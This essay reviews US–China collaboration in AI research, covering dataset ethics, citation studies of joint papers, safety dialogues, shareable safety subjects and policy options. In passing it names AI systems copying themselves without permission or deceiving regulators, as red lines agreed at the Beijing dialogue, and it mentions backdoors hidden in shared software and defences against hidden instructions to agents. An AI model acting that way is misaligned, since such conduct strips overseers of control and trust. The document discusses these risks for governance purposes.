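In 2014, researchers at Duke University filmed students walking across campus. They released the footage in 2016 as Duke-MTMC, a dataset for training software to follow people from one camera to the next. Duke withdrew it in 2019 because the researchers hadn't obtained the students' consent. Zhao and colleagues wrote that researchers in China kept using it, and that Americans couldn't know whether the Chinese researchers would have changed their minds, because nobody had discussed it with them.

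The evidence for this is weak. Zhao and colleagues cite three papers, from 2017, 2018 and 2019, as examples of use after the withdrawal. Two of them came out before Duke withdrew the data, and their first authors worked at the University of Technology Sydney, not in China. The third could easily have been finished before the withdrawal. Princeton researchers provided stronger evidence of continued use in 2021, when they reported that papers using Duke-MTMC still appeared after the withdrawal, partly because copies remained online. But they were describing a general problem with withdrawn datasets, not one specific to China.

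Zhao and colleagues also mention Market-1501, a similar dataset from Tsinghua that researchers were still using in 2021 and 2022. The 2022 paper they cite had co-authors at Microsoft, so working with an American company didn't stop a Chinese team from using such data. This is only one paper, but it illustrates how collaborators may share a low standard.

We therefore can't learn from the Duke case whether exchange changes practice, because there was hardly any exchange. A proper test would compare research groups in China that had American co-authors with groups that didn't, and see which stopped using the dataset sooner after 2019. Nobody seems to have done this. Conferences could change practice more directly by rejecting papers that use withdrawn data. Chinese researchers might accept such a rule more readily if they had helped write it, but Zhao and colleagues found that the first draft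 of NeurIPS's code of ethics had no authors based in Asia.

### Do joint papers have more impact?

Researchers in China and the United States wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, according to Georgetown University data in Jassem's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such papers receive more citations than others.

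They used 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 and assigned each one to the country of its last author. A paper counted as joint if its last author worked in one country and at least one co-author worked in the other. Joint papers tend to have larger teams, and the Chinese-led ones come more often from top institutions, so a simple comparison would be unfair. AlShebli and colleagues therefore matched joint papers with papers from the same country that had the same year, team size and last author's institution, but no partner in the other country. They then compared average citations in the first two years:

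*gain = (joint papers' average − matched papers' average) ÷ matched papers' average*

For example, if joint papers averaged 12 citations and matched papers averaged 10, the gain would be 20%. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors had a gain throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no gain in the first decade but a significant one in the last five years.

This doesn't prove that collaboration causes the extra citations, because stronger researchers may collaborate more. AlShebli and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing joint papers with other papers by the same last author, and the gain remained. But a professor at Tsinghua might invite a Stanford colleague only to her most promising projects. The comparison also didn't account for how good the other co-authors were, so a joint paper might do well because the Stanford colleague is excellent, rather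 than because the two work in different countries.

Joint papers may also be cited more because more people know about them, even if they are no better. A co-author in Boston can tell American colleagues about a paper they would otherwise have missed, which fits the citation discount that Qiu and colleagues found in chemistry. The citation gain remained when AlShebli's team left out citations from the lead author's own country, but that check doesn't remove the effect of a well-connected partner abroad. Joint teams also placed a larger share of their papers in five leading conferences where reviewers don't see authors' names. This is better evidence of quality, although reviewers can often identify the authors by finding a preprint, and ambitious teams submit to those conferences more often.

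The best test would use an event that ended collaborations for reasons unrelated to their quality. In 2018, the US National Institutes of Health began investigating hundreds of scientists, mostly over money from China. According to AlShebli's team, a study by Jia and colleagues found a marked drop in joint US–China life-science work afterwards. A comparable study in AI could test whether researchers who lost a partner then produced less influential papers.

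Much of the joint work depends on scientists who have moved between countries. AI scientists who moved from the United States to China wrote 54% of their later papers with someone in America, compared with 3% for similar scientists in China who hadn't moved. Those who moved from China to the United States wrote 42% of their later papers with someone in China, compared with 1.5% for similar scientists in America who hadn't moved. A decade after moving, the scientists in China were working with people in America less than at first, while those in America were working with people in China slightly more. If visa rules keep today's students in China, the loss of joint papers could continue for many years.

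China may also need the United States less than many Americans assume. In an exploratory comparison of citations, AlShebli and colleagues found that China was America's most valuable partner, but that China did better working with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than with the United States.

None of this makes AI more responsible by itself. Deep residual learning, a heavily cited method from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, improved both medical imaging and face recognition. What people work on together matters for responsibility, and so does whether they act on what they agree.

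### What joint efforts have produced

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together without their governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, compared this kind of contact to the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept talking through the Cold War. In 2023, participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In Beijing in 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants issued another statement, on keeping advanced AI under human control.

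No major developer is known to have adopted the one-third target. The red lines may have influenced the ones Shanghai AI Lab used in its 2025 tests, but the lab could also have taken the idea from Western companies.

Two other projects produced shared accounts of the science. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews evidence on what AI can do and how it might go wrong. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated experts to advise on it. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 lists research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 people, including researchers from Tsinghua, OpenAI and Anthropic. It highlights problems that competing companies and countries would all benefit from solving. Unlike the report, which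 is itself joint work, the consensus mainly shows that its participants want more collaboration.

China has also set up or proposed institutions of its own. Since February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association has linked existing bodies such as Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It seems mainly to represent China in discussions abroad. It gives foreign safety institutes a contact in China, but lacks their power to test models for a government. In July 2025, China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Gallo and colleagues see it as part of a Chinese effort to lead global rule-making while the United States loosens its own rules. Setting up a new organisation wouldn't show that developers had changed anything, and it couldn't settle much between the two countries if the United States didn't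 join.

Company promises are easier to check. In May 2024, Zhipu joined Western developers in signing the Seoul commitments, agreeing to publish a plan for managing severe risks. In 2025, the American evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such a plan, none of them Chinese. Several Western signatories hadn't published one either.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither government has explained how the other could check. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to new talks on AI safety. China's commerce ministry announced in September that the first had taken place during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first only under the trade arrangement. Including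 AI in trade negotiations ensures that senior officials attend, but either side could suspend the AI talks in an argument over tariffs.

During Xi's visit to Washington later in September, the two sides agreed to meet again in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also promised to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the official texts, in which the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China called them the "AI Dialogue". The difference comes from President Trump's dislike of the term AI and doesn't mean that the talks cover only superhuman systems.

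As of 17 November the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. No outcome of a November round seems to have been made public by early December. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages between named officials would be better evidence of that habit than another joint announcement.

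Some Americans support the talks for a less cooperative reason. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former officials expected the talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it will probably make them more guarded.

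### Which subjects rivals can share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that stop anyone setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects in AI with the same advantage. They considered four risks: that joint work makes AI more powerful everywhere, that it helps a rival catch up, that it exposes other sensitive information, and that it gives someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

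In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked where the two countries already agree. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies, and sorted 430 passages by subject. They rated the overlap on a subject as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it differed.

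Standards for reliable AI products rate well on both criteria, while joint tests of a model's ability to help with biological weapons rate worse. The ratings below are for the broader categories that include these two subjects.

| Criterion | Reliability standards | Tests for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Makes AI more powerful everywhere | Minimal risk | Minimal to moderate |
| Helps a rival catch up | Minimal risk | Minimal to moderate |
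| Exposes other sensitive information | Minimal risk | Moderate |
| Gives an opportunity to do harm | Minimal risk | Minimal to moderate |
| Existing agreement | Strong | Moderate |

Reliability standards mostly record what engineers in both countries already know. For example, they could specify how often an AI customer-service agent may fail before a company has to fix it. Companies that sell abroad benefit from meeting one standard instead of two. The main danger is political, since countries and companies often push for standards that suit their own products.

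A useful biological test, on the other hand, may have to include expert knowledge about making weapons. It also relies on techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival could use to improve its own systems. The United States and China also define such tests somewhat differently. In American documents, the test measures whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than the internet already does. A Chinese state think tank instead listed hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography.

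Siddiqui and colleagues still want the two governments to discuss these tests. The higher risk doesn't rule this out, because officials can agree on which dangers to test for, and what result should stop a release, without exchanging any test questions. University researchers would be wise to avoid joint work on the questions themselves.

Bucknall and colleagues also favour joint research on verification, or ways to check claims about an AI system. For example, a developer might prove how much computing power it used to train a model without handing the model over. A rival could hide a flaw in the checking software to cheat later, but developing the software in public and paying people to find flaws would make that harder. With such tools, a promise to slow down AI development could eventually be credible.

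A common definition of an AI incident would be another low-risk subject to work on, and the new channel will need such a definition. The two methods give somewhat different results here. Agreeing on a definition gives away very little, but Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap on disclosing information about AI systems.

Both sets of ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. Siddiqui's team collected its documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. Bucknall's team judged the risks of each subject but not the benefits of working on it together, so a subject could be rated safe to share because it hardly matters.

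### Objections to working together

Critics worry above all that collaboration helps China catch up. Their best example is Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, founded in 1998, which trained people who went on to lead much of China's AI industry. According to AlShebli and colleagues, scientists who move from the United States to China are also more experienced and productive than those who move the other way.

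The usual reply is that China has made most of its progress alone. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that more than 70% of China's AI papers had only Chinese authors, while under 12% were written jointly with Americans. This is a good reason to doubt that ending joint work would stop China's progress. But paper counts don't measure tacit knowledge, and a few years in a great laboratory may matter more than a hundred ordinary papers. The objection to collaboration is therefore much stronger for a long placement in a company that trains frontier models than for a joint paper on a public dataset. Knowledge also moves in both directions, as deep residual learning shows.

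The risk of military use is harder to dismiss. In 2024, the Republican majority on a US House committee on China reported that it had found almost 9,000 papers with both Pentagon funding and Chinese co-authors. More than 2,000 had co-authors with direct ties to China's defence research and industry. The count covers all sciences, and the committee was looking for a scandal, but the ties were visible in the affiliations listed on the papers. Chinese military researchers can also use Western work without a partner. Reuters reported the same year that some of them had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model, which anyone could download. Avoiding civilian Chinese co-authors would not have prevented that, but it is still sensible to avoid joint projects with defence laboratories, which would give them training and advice they can't download. Chinese researchers have reason to be just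 as careful about American partners with Pentagon contracts.

Collaboration can also lend respectability to surveillance. In 2018, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began a partnership with the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek. In October 2019, the American government put iFlytek on a trade blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities, and MIT ended the partnership a few months later. Supporters of engagement say that a Western partner can argue for consent and privacy from the inside, but there is no evidence in the Duke case that anyone did, and a Chinese co-author who agreed might not be able to say so publicly. A stronger argument for engagement is that most AI research has nothing to do with surveillance. A university can refuse all work on tracking and identifying people, whichever country it comes from, and continue with the rest.

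Another complaint is that the exchange isn't fair. Chinese researchers can read almost everything that Americans publish, while Chinese data laws and secrecy rules limit what partners in China can send back. A Western team might share its patient records and get only summary tables in return. On the other hand, Chinese companies publish the weights of models comparable to ones whose weights American companies keep secret, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues heard of Western meetings about Chinese AI that excluded Chinese participants. Partners can solve most of this by agreeing beforehand that both teams will have the same access to data and code and that neither will start until the approvals arrive.

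The hardest objection to answer is that individuals suffer for their governments' disputes. Using a name-based classifier, AlShebli's team estimated that 98.8% of the AI scientists moving from China to the United States, and 96.0% of those going the other way, had Asian ancestry. Suspicion of collaboration therefore falls mostly on one group, as it did during the China Initiative. Scientists in China also have to worry that their own authorities may restrict their travel or question their contacts. A tenured professor in Toronto takes much less risk than her former student in Hefei, so the student should decide how visible the project is.

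### A ban, case-by-case review or safety work only

The strictest response would be to ban joint AI research. CSET's *Research impact, research output, and the role of international collaboration* estimated how much the output of China and its partners for 2010 to 2019 would shrink without their joint papers. The partners lost a larger share than China did, partly because the same number of papers is a larger share of a smaller output. If two countries share ten papers, a country with 50 papers loses 20% of its output and one with 100 loses 10%. The estimate also counts every joint paper as lost, though the researchers might have written other papers instead. Still, a ban would do considerable harm, and Chinese researchers could still read American papers and download American models. It would also harm safety research, where China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner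 since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

A second option is to review each project. Many universities already check partners against sanctions lists and ask about military links. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these checks rarely consider the specific technology, so a reviewer may know a lot about a Chinese university without knowing whether the method is dangerous.

Allowing only safety work is a possible compromise, but researchers can stretch the "safety" label. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots much more useful and profitable. Four hypothetical projects show how the policies differ.

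| Project | Ban | Case-by-case review | Safety work only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tuberculosis in X-rays, with a Shanghai hospital | Stops it | Allows it if patient data stay in China | Stops it |
| Tracking people across cameras, with a police university | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Protecting AI agents from hidden instructions, with Tsinghua | Stops it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Measuring how well a model can hack, with a defence laboratory | Stops it | Stops it | May allow it |

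The safety-only rule gets two of the four projects wrong. It stops a useful medical project and may let through the most dangerous one, because testing for hacking ability counts as safety research. Review gives the best results here, but only because the imaginary reviewers are sensible. Real reviewers may refuse any project with Chinese involvement to protect themselves, or take so long that the researchers give up.

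Clear rules would help with both problems. Gallo and colleagues recommend exempting early-stage research, before it has commercial value, from research security measures. A university could approve whole subjects in advance, such as reliability standards and defences against hijacking, provided the researchers publish the results and no partner works for the military or police. It could require individual review only for sensitive tests, personal data and long visits to frontier companies, and give a written decision within perhaps 30 days. If a government later objected to an approved project, the university would have to answer for it instead of the researcher with a Chinese name.
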